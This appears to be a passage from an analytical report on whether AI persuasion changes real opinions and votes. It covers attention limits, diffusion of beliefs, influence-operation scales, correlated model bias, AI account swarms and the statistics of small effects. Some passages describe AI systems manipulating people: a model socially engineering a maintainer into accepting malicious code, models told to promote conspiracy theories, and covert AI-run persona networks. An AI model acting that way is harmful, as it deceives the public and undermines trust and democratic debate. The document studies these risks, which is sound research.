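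Even a generous estimate of the effect is small. If all 1,700 people who replied moved as much as Kalla's participants did in the open conversation, support for a policy would rise by 0.36 percentage points across the 100,000, or about 360 people. If the bots changed vote choice by 2 points among those who replied, the campaign would gain about 34 votes, which could matter in a tied local race but in almost no other election.

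Text messages may also deprive AI of one of its main advantages. In the 2026 comparison with elite debaters, the AI lost its lead when it had to wait and write about 55 words at a time, and people rarely welcome a much longer text from a stranger. Bots would still be useful to campaigns because they can hold many conversations at once, even if each conversation is no more persuasive than one with a good volunteer.

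### Is attention the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems persuade people in experiments. But Simon concludes from evidence like this that it is harder to get people's attention and then change a view they already hold. Simon expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for good purposes as well as bad ones. For example, a public health chatbot that could persuade smokers to quit would have little effect if few of them wanted to talk to it.

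Tadepalli goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world. Tadepalli describes experiments as persuasion in "easy mode" because the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs and people trust it by default. Participants also volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep has only a few seconds to get it.

The case for attention as the main constraint is strong wherever a persuader has to approach strangers, and the Meta trial and the texting figure both support it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, also ask whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate, a question that experiments with enforced exposure mostly ignore. Someone who resents hearing from a bot may just delete the message, but may also think less of the candidate who sent it. The campaign would then lose goodwill among the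 98% who never reply, and an experiment that studied only conversations would miss that loss.

Tadepalli's claim that willing participants probably hold weak beliefs is less convincing. Participants in the British policy experiments didn't choose their issue, so their agreeing to take part is weak evidence of how strongly they felt about it. People also seem to stay attentive once a conversation starts. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants on average continued well beyond the two turns required for payment, which suggests that the main obstacle is getting people to start.

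The argument is weakest here because people already choose to start conversations with chatbots. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) calls chatbots an increasingly important source of political information. In the last days before the midterms, its researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts, including requests for voting advice. The researchers supplied the questions, so the audit can't show how often voters ask them unprompted. But a voter who asks a chatbot whom to support has already given it the attention that a campaign would have to buy.

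Kalla's experiment is the closest test of this reply and gives it only limited support. Participants used the chatbot for eight weeks, and its covert argument still changed their views very little on average. But the chatbot could make that argument only when an economic policy came up. People who ask for voting advice raise the subject themselves and want an answer, which may make them more receptive than people who get an unrequested opinion while seeking help with another task. However, votes for well-known candidates are harder to change than policy views. No experiment has yet combined real requests for voting advice with random assignment of the side the chatbot takes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

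Some targets also have to pay attention because it's their job. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in which a model tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge by using social engineering to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers routinely read proposed changes. The institute also mentions state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and recruiters have to read applications. We therefore can't use a take-up of 1% among strangers to estimate how easily an AI could reach maintainers or recruiters.

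### Why the missing swing is weak evidence

Tadepalli also argues from election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages were changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

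This would be good evidence against an enormous effect, such as AI advertising that reliably moved a tenth of the electorate, but poor evidence about anything smaller. The texting campaign's response rate implies an average effect of at most about 0.36 percentage points, even with the depth of Kalla's open conversation. A four-point polling miss is more than ten times as large and would hide it completely.

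Timing is also a problem, because polls miss only the persuasion that happens after people answer them. If an advertisement won over voters in September and they stayed persuaded, October's polls would already count them as Republicans, so the advertisement would have worked without producing a late swing.

The result also does not show how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. They may have spent heavily because they expected to lose, and the advertisements may have narrowed their loss. Most importantly, the $187 million paid for videos and images made with AI. A fake clip of an opponent is still a one-way advertisement, so we can infer very little from its failure about systems that answer objections.

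Foreign influence operations are better evidence for Tadepalli's attention argument. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation reaches real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than today's, and OpenAI can only describe the operations it catches. The AI Security Institute similarly says that recent cases of AI-assisted influence illustrate possible risks but don't show how effective the influence was.

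A campaign could measure the effect of its AI texts far better with a randomized experiment than from election results. Before sending the texts, it could randomly choose a tenth of its voter list not to receive them. Comparing support and turnout in the two groups afterwards would measure the effect of the texts on everyone who received them, including the 98% who didn't reply and anyone who voted for the other side because the bot annoyed them.

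## How influence spreads beyond the people first reached

A randomised trial of campaign texts measures their effect on the people who receive them. But a voter who changes their mind after reading a text may then persuade a spouse or colleague who never got one. An AI system can also have broad influence without anyone passing it on, if millions of people use it and it pushes them all slightly in the same direction.

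### When people pass a belief on

Suppose a chatbot persuades 1,000 people, and each persuaded person goes on to persuade R others on average. If R is 0.3, the first thousand persuade 300 more, who persuade 90, who persuade 27, and so on. As long as R is below 1, these rounds add up to:

total persuaded = people persuaded directly / (1 − R)

Here the total is 1,000 / 0.7, or about 1,429 people, 43% more than the chatbot persuaded directly. An R of 0.5 would double the direct effect, and an R of 0.9 would multiply it by ten. The formula fails when R is 1 or above, because each round is at least as large as the one before and the belief keeps spreading until few new people are left to persuade.

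The formula also works for partial shifts. If the chatbot moves someone by 10 scale points and that person moves three friends by 1 point each, the friends' shifts total 3 points, so R is again 3/10, or 0.3.

The formula assumes that R stays the same in every round, which probably overstates the effect. A friend who half remembers an argument is likely less convincing than the chatbot that made it. If R is 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 afterwards, the extra effect drops from 43% to 33%. The formula also counts every convert as new, although friends tend to know the same people and often agree already. It leaves out opponents, who also talk to their friends.

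Even when the average is right, most chains are very short. If each convert persuades an average of 0.3 people, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, 74% of converts persuade nobody. Fewer than 8% persuade a friend who then persuades somebody else.

Real sharing online looks much like this. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) traced how content and products spread in seven online settings. The vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examined a billion cascades on Twitter and found that popularity depended largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast. A message that reaches millions is therefore more likely to have come from someone with a huge audience than to have spread from friend to friend.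 Neither study measured beliefs or captured conversations at home or at work, but their results make an R near 1 unlikely for an ordinary political argument.

### Believing something and posting it

R also depends on whether people will say in public what they now believe. Costello and colleagues tested this in the last of their conspiracy experiments, in which 1,272 people each talked with one of four AI models. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their chosen theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted people as willing to post if their rating was above 50, and used five language models to judge which side each post took.

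Debunking reduced the share of participants who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote the theory instead.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief, in scale points | Change in share who would post in support, in percentage points |
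|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

The three increases in posting could all be due to chance. Claude moved belief further when it promoted theories than when it debunked them, but it had only a modest effect on what people would post in support of them. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so its row is closer to a debunking result. With every conversation included, debunking shifted posting 28 times as much as promotion did. Limiting the comparison to models that followed their instructions lowers the ratio to about three, which is a fairer measure of how people respond to the two kinds of argument.

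Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false, because being wrong in public can damage their reputation. The gap between debunking and promotion persisted even among participants whose beliefs hadn't shifted toward the AI's position. Changes in belief explained less than a fifth of the variation in changes in posting.

A deep shift in belief therefore doesn't guarantee much onward spread. The experiment can't be used to estimate R, because the mock posts had no readers and nobody knows whom real ones would have persuaded. It also used conspiracy theories, and being wrong about those is unusually embarrassing. People may be much more willing to repeat a new opinion about a topic such as tuition fees.

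### The Breakout Scale

Influence operations are organised and at least partly covert attempts to sway public debate. Investigators can rarely survey the people an operation reached, so they often rank operations by how far their content visibly spread. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) divides operations into six categories.

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
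| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

An operation moves to a higher category when its content spreads to a new community or platform, and later when a newsroom, a celebrity or a government picks it up. The categories don't depend on audience size, so a story on a small radio station can reach Category Four, while a post read by a million members of one online community stays at Category One. A call for violence puts an operation in the top category even if almost nobody sees it.

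None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from May 2024, scored above 2 on this six-point scale. Those operations mainly used AI to write posts and comments, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

Some AI-assisted operations have since scored much higher. The table draws on OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) gives the ratings for the two campaigns in the October report and describes them as the first that OpenAI has considered high-impact.

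| Operation | What it did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably from China | Posted comments and cartoons on X attacking American technology policy | 1 |
| French advertising agency | Ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts | 2 |
| Istanbul technology company | Ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site aimed at Malaysia | 2 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Broadcast slanted stories daily on FM radio | 4 |
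| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists | 4 |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia | Ran a supposed Latin American think tank that fed propaganda to the press | 5 |

The three operations at the bottom all used outlets that already had an audience. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. Anthropic similarly saw the widest real audiences where state media distributed the content.

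These scores are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI's writing was. The Russian operators behind "Dark Clark" seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, while much of the think tank's original content came from Latin American employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. In the Central African Republic, the operators did use Claude to write scripts, but they also used it to draft employment contracts and decide which staff to fire. AI saved these organisations labour, but they reached their audiences through the radio station and the press.

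The higher scores mean that the 2024 scores, which Tadepalli cites as evidence that these operations fail, no longer describe the whole record. They don't show that AI-assisted operations have become more successful on average, because companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found.

### Spread without belief, and belief without spread

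Brookings, which published the scale, presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. This means analysts can use it within days of finding an operation, but also that an article gets the same score whether its readers believe it or laugh at it.

"Bogus Bylines" reached Category Four even though its articles often drew few comments or reactions. During protests in Bolivia, "Dark Clark" released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government issued a denial, so officials evidently thought the rumour worth answering, but this doesn't show how many residents believed it.

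There is more direct evidence that content can be widely viewed without being widely believed. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 false items that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated and that were, or might have been, made with AI. Together, the items had tens of millions of views. The researchers judged that 66 of them had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, in 24 cases because evidence showed that too few people believed them.

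An operation can also have a deep effect despite a low score. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations meant to go viral but not those that work by building relationships. A false friend who spends months winning over one government adviser might never score above Category One. The paper proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations with AI, integration into communities, and the information contained in the models.

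### Why a shared lean adds up

The second route to breadth is for many people to take advice from the same source, which requires no sharing between them. Suppose a million people take advice on a referendum, and each adviser's bias typically moves a person's opinion by about 1 point towards yes or no on a 100-point scale. If there are 10,000 advisers with equal followings and unrelated biases, most of the pushes cancel out, and the average opinion typically moves by only 1/√10,000, or 0.01 points. If everybody uses the same AI assistant, the pushes all go in the same direction, and the average moves by about 1 point. If opinions are spread evenly along the scale, that shift takes about 10,000 people past the midpoint, compared with a net change of about 100 when the advisers are independent.

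Each person moves about as far in both cases, and about as many people move, so depth and breadth are about the same. The effect on the referendum differs only because the pushes differ in direction.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. If there are n advisers, s is the size of a typical bias and ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' biases, the typical movement of the average is:

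s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 10,000 advisers and a correlation of only 0.1, the average moves by about 0.32 points, more than thirty times as much as with no correlation. Adding another 10,000 advisers would hardly reduce that movement. Competition between AI companies therefore protects voters only to the extent that the companies' models lean in different directions.

Different models can easily lean the same way, because they learn from similar text and search the same web. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little mainstream news coverage. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%. The Index deliberately chose questions that target a weak spot, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.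 But the two models, from different companies, failed in the same direction, apparently because they found the same sites.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools both repeated the false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who checked one assistant against the other could have taken their agreement as evidence that the claims were true.

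### Writing assistants with opinions

How much an AI's lean moves each user is a separate question, and some of the best evidence comes from tools that suggest the next few words as people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others used a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People who used the assistant were more likely to favour its side, both in their posts, which 500 independent judges evaluated, and in a survey afterwards.

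*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them beforehand or afterwards did not remove the effect. The suggestions also had more influence than similar arguments shown as ordinary text, so new information can't fully explain the effect. People may come to agree with a sentence partly because they have just used it as their own.

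These results make a shared lean plausible but don't show how large it would be in daily life. Participants wrote about the chosen issue because the researchers asked them to, and they answered the attitude questions soon afterwards. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, where issues had to come up naturally, covert argument had no clear effect on average.

Unlike other chatbots, writing assistants help produce text for other people to read. A slanted suggestion can reach readers who have never used the assistant, and they will take it for the writer's own opinion. A user who accepts a suggested sentence to save time can spread a view without being persuaded of it. The model in which each persuaded person persuades R others would miss this, since it counts only what persuaded people pass on.

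### One operator posing as a crowd

Coordinated AI accounts share a bias but appear independent. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that one operator could soon run large groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, join online communities and adjust to how people respond. Older bot networks were easier to catch because they tended to repeat themselves, whereas AI can give every account its own style and history.

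Posts can influence readers even if no single post is persuasive, because people judge what is reasonable to believe partly by how many others seem to believe it. Ten neighbours who reach the same conclusion separately are better evidence than one who repeats it ten times. If all ten are actually accounts controlled by one operator, readers will give them far too much weight.

Some of the tools for spreading influence beyond the people first reached exist. The platform aimed at Malaysia made its thousand accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and it sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and other sensitive divisions. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. This shows what operators want and can build, but it isn't evidence that any Malaysian voter changed their mind.

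Large networks have had little success so far. Neither the thousand accounts in that operation nor the 250 run from France spread into real communities. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a Russian campaign in October 2026 in which more than 1,000 fake accounts produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days. The posts drew little authentic engagement, and by 10 October only about 38,000 of the quote-posts remained visible, because X had suspended accounts. Alethea does not say that AI ran these accounts, so the case is stronger evidence against the effectiveness of sheer volume than against that of the adaptive swarms Schroeder and colleagues have in mind. Tadepalli mentions another network, of several hundred fake accounts arguing against American controls on chip exports, and doubts that it changed anyone's mind, a reasonable view but one based on personal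 impression.

Investigators are also more likely to catch a thousand accounts created in the same week and posting in bursts than a dozen that spend a year making friends in a local forum, and nobody knows how many of the quieter networks exist. Anthropic disrupted the French network before it could build an audience, so the network's failure is weak evidence about what it might have achieved later. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise treats AI's ability to increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns as clearer than those campaigns' influence on public opinion. There is fairly good evidence that large numbers of fake accounts aren't enough on their own to spread influence, but too little evidence to rule out the possibility that patient, well-disguised swarms could do so.

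Coordinated campaigns might also succeed when few people read their posts. The Russian network linked to fabricated articles on clones of real news sites, and Alethea warns that Google has already indexed these articles and that chatbots could find and cite them. A false story that almost nobody read on X could then reach voters in an answer from a chatbot they trust. The story's Breakout score would measure very little of that audience, because the answers appear in private conversations.

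## Why small shifts are hard to detect

The number of participants needed to detect a shift grows very quickly as the shift shrinks, so an ordinary survey experiment would almost certainly miss a shift of a tenth of a point.

Suppose researchers give *n* people a persuasive conversation and another *n* people a neutral one. Even if the persuasion does nothing, the two groups' average ratings will differ a little, because the groups contain different people. The typical size of this chance difference is the *standard error*:

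standard error = σ × √(2/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. But a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test in only half of all studies, since chance is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Most researchers aim for 80%, which takes a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the effect δ equal to 2.80 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

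people per group = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a shift one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 scale points. The last column shows the cost of surveying both groups at $5 per completed survey, an example price from Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*.

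| True shift, in scale points | People per group | Cost of surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | $980 |
| 3 | 1,090 | $10,900 |
| 1 | 9,800 | $98,000 |
| 0.1 | 980,000 | $9.8 million |

Yes-or-no questions are noisier. When about half of people support a policy, the standard deviation of the answers is 50 percentage points, so detecting a change of 1 percentage point takes about 39,000 people per group. Kalla's eight-week experiment estimated an effect of 0.034 standard deviations for covert argument. A study that didn't use earlier ratings would need about 13,600 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably. That is roughly thirteen times as many as Kalla's experiment had in each group, if its groups were equal in size.

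### Profitable campaigns that look like failures

Advertisers have faced this problem for decades, with larger samples than any study of AI persuasion. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. Yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an interval that wide might be unable to tell a 50% profit from a 50% loss.

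An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), uses a typical retail campaign to explain why. The campaign lasts two weeks and costs 14 cents per person. Customers spend an average of $7 in that time, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit. If the advertisements raise sales by 5%, or 35 cents per person, gross profit rises by 17.5 cents per person, a healthy 25% return on the cost of the campaign.

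By the formula above, detecting that $0.35 takes 15.7 × 75² / 0.35², or about 721,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 100,000 per group would fail to find any effect 74% of the time, even with a slightly more lenient test. The smallest effect that such an experiment could detect with 80% power is about $0.94, more than three times the $0.28 at which the campaign breaks even. An effect between those two amounts would be profitable, but the experiment could easily miss it.

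Finding out whether the campaign made a profit is far harder than finding out whether it had any effect. The retailer would have to detect the 7-cent difference between $0.35 and the break-even $0.28, which takes about 18 million people per group. Only three of the 25 real experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could do so for a 10% return, which would have required the median retail experiment to be 61 times larger.

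A message that costs little to send can be worth sending even if its effect is small, and small effects are the hardest to measure. If adding a sentence meant to persuade to a chatbot's answer costs almost nothing, a company or government could have good reason to add it even if no affordable experiment would show that it worked.

### More data, same bias

Platforms have records on hundreds of millions of users, but comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't has the same flaw as comparing frequent viewers with occasional ones. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that supplies data to advertisers, called this method "straightforward" and used it to report a 300% improvement among people who had seen an ad. Lewis and Rao quote this as a warning, arguing that if advertising worked that well, its price should have been at least ten times higher.

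In the retail example, the advertisements explain only about 0.0005% of the variation in what people spend. Suppose viewers and non-viewers also differ in some way the analyst has overlooked, and that this difference explains 0.01% of the variation. That amounts to a gap of $1.50 per person, more than four times the advertisements' true effect. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the estimate but wouldn't correct this error.

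Lewis and Rao also give an example in which the bias is 600 times the effect. The advertisement has to convert only 1 person in 6,000 to pay for itself, and the people it targets are "10%" more likely to buy anyway. The figure of 600 is right only if that means 10 percentage points, which would be much stronger than the very modest targeting they describe. If it means a relative increase of 10%, say from 1% of people buying to 1.1%, the bias is about six times the effect, which is still more than enough to ruin the estimate.

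A study that used chat logs to compare people who do and don't discuss a referendum with an assistant would have the same problem. The two groups probably differ by much more than a tenth of a point before any conversation begins.

### When most people ignore the invitation

The sample sizes so far assume that everyone in the treated group takes in the message. In the field, low take-up shrinks the average shift. If 1% of people accept an invitation to chat and the conversation moves them by 10 points, the average shift among everyone invited is only 0.1 points. Detecting that shift with a simple comparison of invited and uninvited people requires 980,000 people in each group. About 9,800 of those invited would have the conversation, and the other 970,000 would only add noise. In a laboratory, 98 conversations would be enough to detect the same 10-point shift.

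Dilution is less extreme in door-to-door canvassing, but it still makes experiments expensive. Broockman and colleagues imagine canvassers who reach 20% of the people on their list and raise support by 5 percentage points among them, or 1 point across the whole list. Detecting this takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 if everyone answered the door. At $3 per visit and $5 per response, dilution raises the cost from $20,800 to $520,000. This assumes that everyone answers the survey. If only 10% do, the canvassers have to visit 400,000 people, and the visits alone cost $1.2 million.

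Researchers can avoid most of this increase in sample size by inviting both groups to a conversation. Those who accept get the persuasive conversation if they are in the treated group, or a chat about something unrelated if they are in the control group. The researchers then compare only those who accepted. *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* (Nickerson, 2005) explains this *placebo* design with examples from voter mobilisation. With a 1% take-up, inviting 9,800 people per group produces the 98 participants per group needed to detect a 10-point effect. The study needs about 20,000 people instead of nearly 2 million, and only about 200 of them have to answer the final survey.

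The design depends on the same kinds of people accepting the invitation in both groups. An invitation to discuss immigration would attract different people from an invitation to discuss gardening, so both groups must see the same wording until they accept. The placebo chat must not change the attitude the researchers are measuring, and people must not drop out of the two groups for different reasons.

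Comparison with a placebo group also misses any effect of the invitation itself, such as the goodwill a campaign loses among people who resent texts from bots. Measuring that effect requires a third group that receives no invitation, and the comparison with that group again needs a very large sample.

### Recording an advertisement without showing it

Online advertisers have often used charity appeals as placebos, but these cost as much to show as real advertisements and no longer work well. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a test that compares an advertisement for luxury shoes with one for a charity that rescues sea turtles. Modern platforms learn who clicks on what, so they would soon show the shoe advertisement to people who like fashion and the turtle advertisement to people who like nature. The two audiences would then differ in how many shoes they would have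 bought without seeing either advertisement.

Their alternative is the *ghost ad*. When someone in the control group opens a web page, the platform records whether the shoe ad would have won the space and shows whichever ad wins without it. Researchers can then compare people who saw the shoe ad with people who would have seen it. Because websites sometimes refuse an ad at the last moment, Google's version predicts exposure in both groups by running a simulated auction before the real one. In a test with an online sports retailer, the prediction identified 96.8% of the people who saw the ads, and the campaign raised sales by 10.8%.

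If 1% of eligible people would see an advertisement and it moved them by 10 points, ghost ads would reduce the number of people needed per group from 980,000 to 9,800, just as a placebo does for invitations. But unlike a placebo, ghost ads can't identify who would have accepted an offer, only who would have seen it, because a platform can't know who would have clicked on an advertisement it never showed.

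A campaign that invites strangers to chat needs to send the control group real placebo invitations. For arguments slipped into ordinary conversations, an assistant's developer could use the ghost method, recording each time the assistant would have made its argument to someone in the control group. Only the first occasion for each person would be comparable across the two groups, because hearing the argument may change what a user talks about next. These records would also show how many people covert persuasion reaches.

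### Getting more from each participant

A first rating makes an estimate more precise, so a study needs fewer people. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². Broockman and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.5 for single questions in a canvassing experiment on attitudes to abortion. When they combined many questions into an index, the correlation rose to 0.9, because errors in individual answers partly cancelled out. The table applies those correlations to the sample sizes above.

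| True shift, in scale points | No earlier rating | One earlier question | Index of many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 74 | 19 |
| 1 | 9,800 | 7,400 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 980,000 | 740,000 | 190,000 |

The index cuts the necessary sample by about four fifths, and a correlation of 0.95 would roughly halve it again. The gain would probably be smaller for an obscure policy that people hadn't thought about before the survey, because opinions on abortion are unusually settled. Data that researchers buy is much less useful than data they collect. In one study that Broockman and colleagues cite, voter records and commercial data predicted so little of people's presidential preferences that using them would reduce the necessary sample by only 0.5%.

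Some researchers avoid asking the same question twice because they fear that the first answer will change how people respond to the persuasion. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston argue in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that designs with repeated questions are underused for this reason. They conclude that these designs make estimates more precise without changing the effect being measured.

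Researchers can also repeat the questions after the conversation and average the answers, but this helps only while the effect lasts. Lewis and Rao show that adding another week of sales data makes an effect harder to detect if that week's effect is less than about half the average of the earlier weeks. If advertising raised sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, adding a third week would help only if that week's effect was above 1.75%. The rule applies only loosely to attitudes, which don't vary from week to week as sales do. But less than half of an AI conversation's effect often remains after a month, so a follow-up at that point is better suited to measuring persistence than to increasing power.

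When one experiment is too small to detect an effect, researchers can combine many. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, pooled 432 experiments on Google's advertising network, with an average of 4 million users each. Of the 184 with data on purchases, sign-ups and similar actions, only 53 showed a significant increase, so most of these advertisers couldn't have shown that their own campaign worked. But if none of the campaigns had any effect, chance would have produced only about five such results. The pooled data leave no reasonable doubt that this kind of advertising works on average, with a median increase of 8%, but the other 131 advertisers still can't use them to determine whether their own campaigns worked.

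### What pooled campaign experiments found

Political campaigns are a good test of these methods because researchers have combined enough experiments to measure effects that no single study could. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 field experiments on American campaigns, 40 from earlier research and 9 new ones. The new experiments used placebo conversations, baseline surveys and multi-question indexes, and increased the evidence on face-to-face and telephone persuasion in general elections more than tenfold.

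Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Earlier experiments suggest that contact in the last two months persuades about 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 at the most optimistic. Contact many months before the election had an immediate effect of about 3 percentage points, excluding one outlying study. Such effects faded in the two earlier studies that checked whether they lasted. Campaigns also had clear effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

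One voter in 800 is 0.125 percentage points. A campaign would have to contact about 2.5 million people and compare them with another 2.5 million to detect an effect that small in a single experiment without earlier ratings. Kalla and Broockman call the effect "substantively zero", which is a fair description for a campaign manager deciding whether to pay for another round of canvassing. But if the effect were real, contacting 10 million people would gain 12,500 votes, or about 57,000 if the effect were one voter in 175. Their evidence neither shows that these votes exist nor rules them out, and they would matter to anyone who could reach that many people cheaply.

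*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. The experiments used forced exposure, showing 34,000 people either real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot moved support for presidential candidates in 2024 by more, 2 to 3 points, although the studies asked different questions.

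The estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 2.1. So even 34,000 people weren't enough to determine whether the advertisements changed any votes. The effects also varied little between Democrats and Republicans or between attacks and positive messages, which is some evidence that the effect wasn't large in any of these groups.

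Other large studies have also found that political advertising has small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised online advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times and measured the results in official precinct vote counts, which avoids the cost of surveys. They found a small, fairly precisely estimated effect on the Democratic vote share. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Tappin, Slezak and colleagues, analysed 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested in 2018 and 2020, and found small but meaningful differences in how well they persuaded. The tests had more than 500,000 respondents, but only about 800 per advertisement. On a yes-or-no question, a comparison of two groups of 800 could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so campaigns that use one such test to choose between advertisements will often be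 choosing based on random variation.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A study that is too small usually misses the effect, and when it finds one, it greatly overestimates its size. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 1 point and researchers test it on 98 people per group, again with a standard deviation of 25. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so a result has to reach 7 points to be significant. Any significant result is therefore at least seven times as large as the true effect. Lewis and Rao note that Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this overestimate the "exaggeration factor".

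The table shows what would happen if many teams ran the same study of this 1-point effect.

| People per group | Share of studies with a significant result | Average size of those results | Share of those results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 6% | 8.4 points | 21% |
| 980 | 14% | 2.8 points | 2% |
| 9,800 | 80% | 1.1 points | Almost none |

If journals published only the significant results from the smallest studies, readers would conclude that chatbots shift people's views by about 8 points and sometimes shift them in the opposite direction.

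Coppock and colleagues show that this filter would have removed all but four of the 59 effects on candidate ratings in their own experiments, each of which had 1,000 or 2,000 participants. Three of the four were negative, meaning that the advertisement seemed to backfire, and one was positive. The paper gives the positive result as more than 0.5 points, but a correction, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, puts the largest positive estimate in the study at 0.432, almost nine times the average of all 59 effects. Coppock and colleagues point out that theorists who saw only those four results might have invented explanations for why some advertisements work and others don't.

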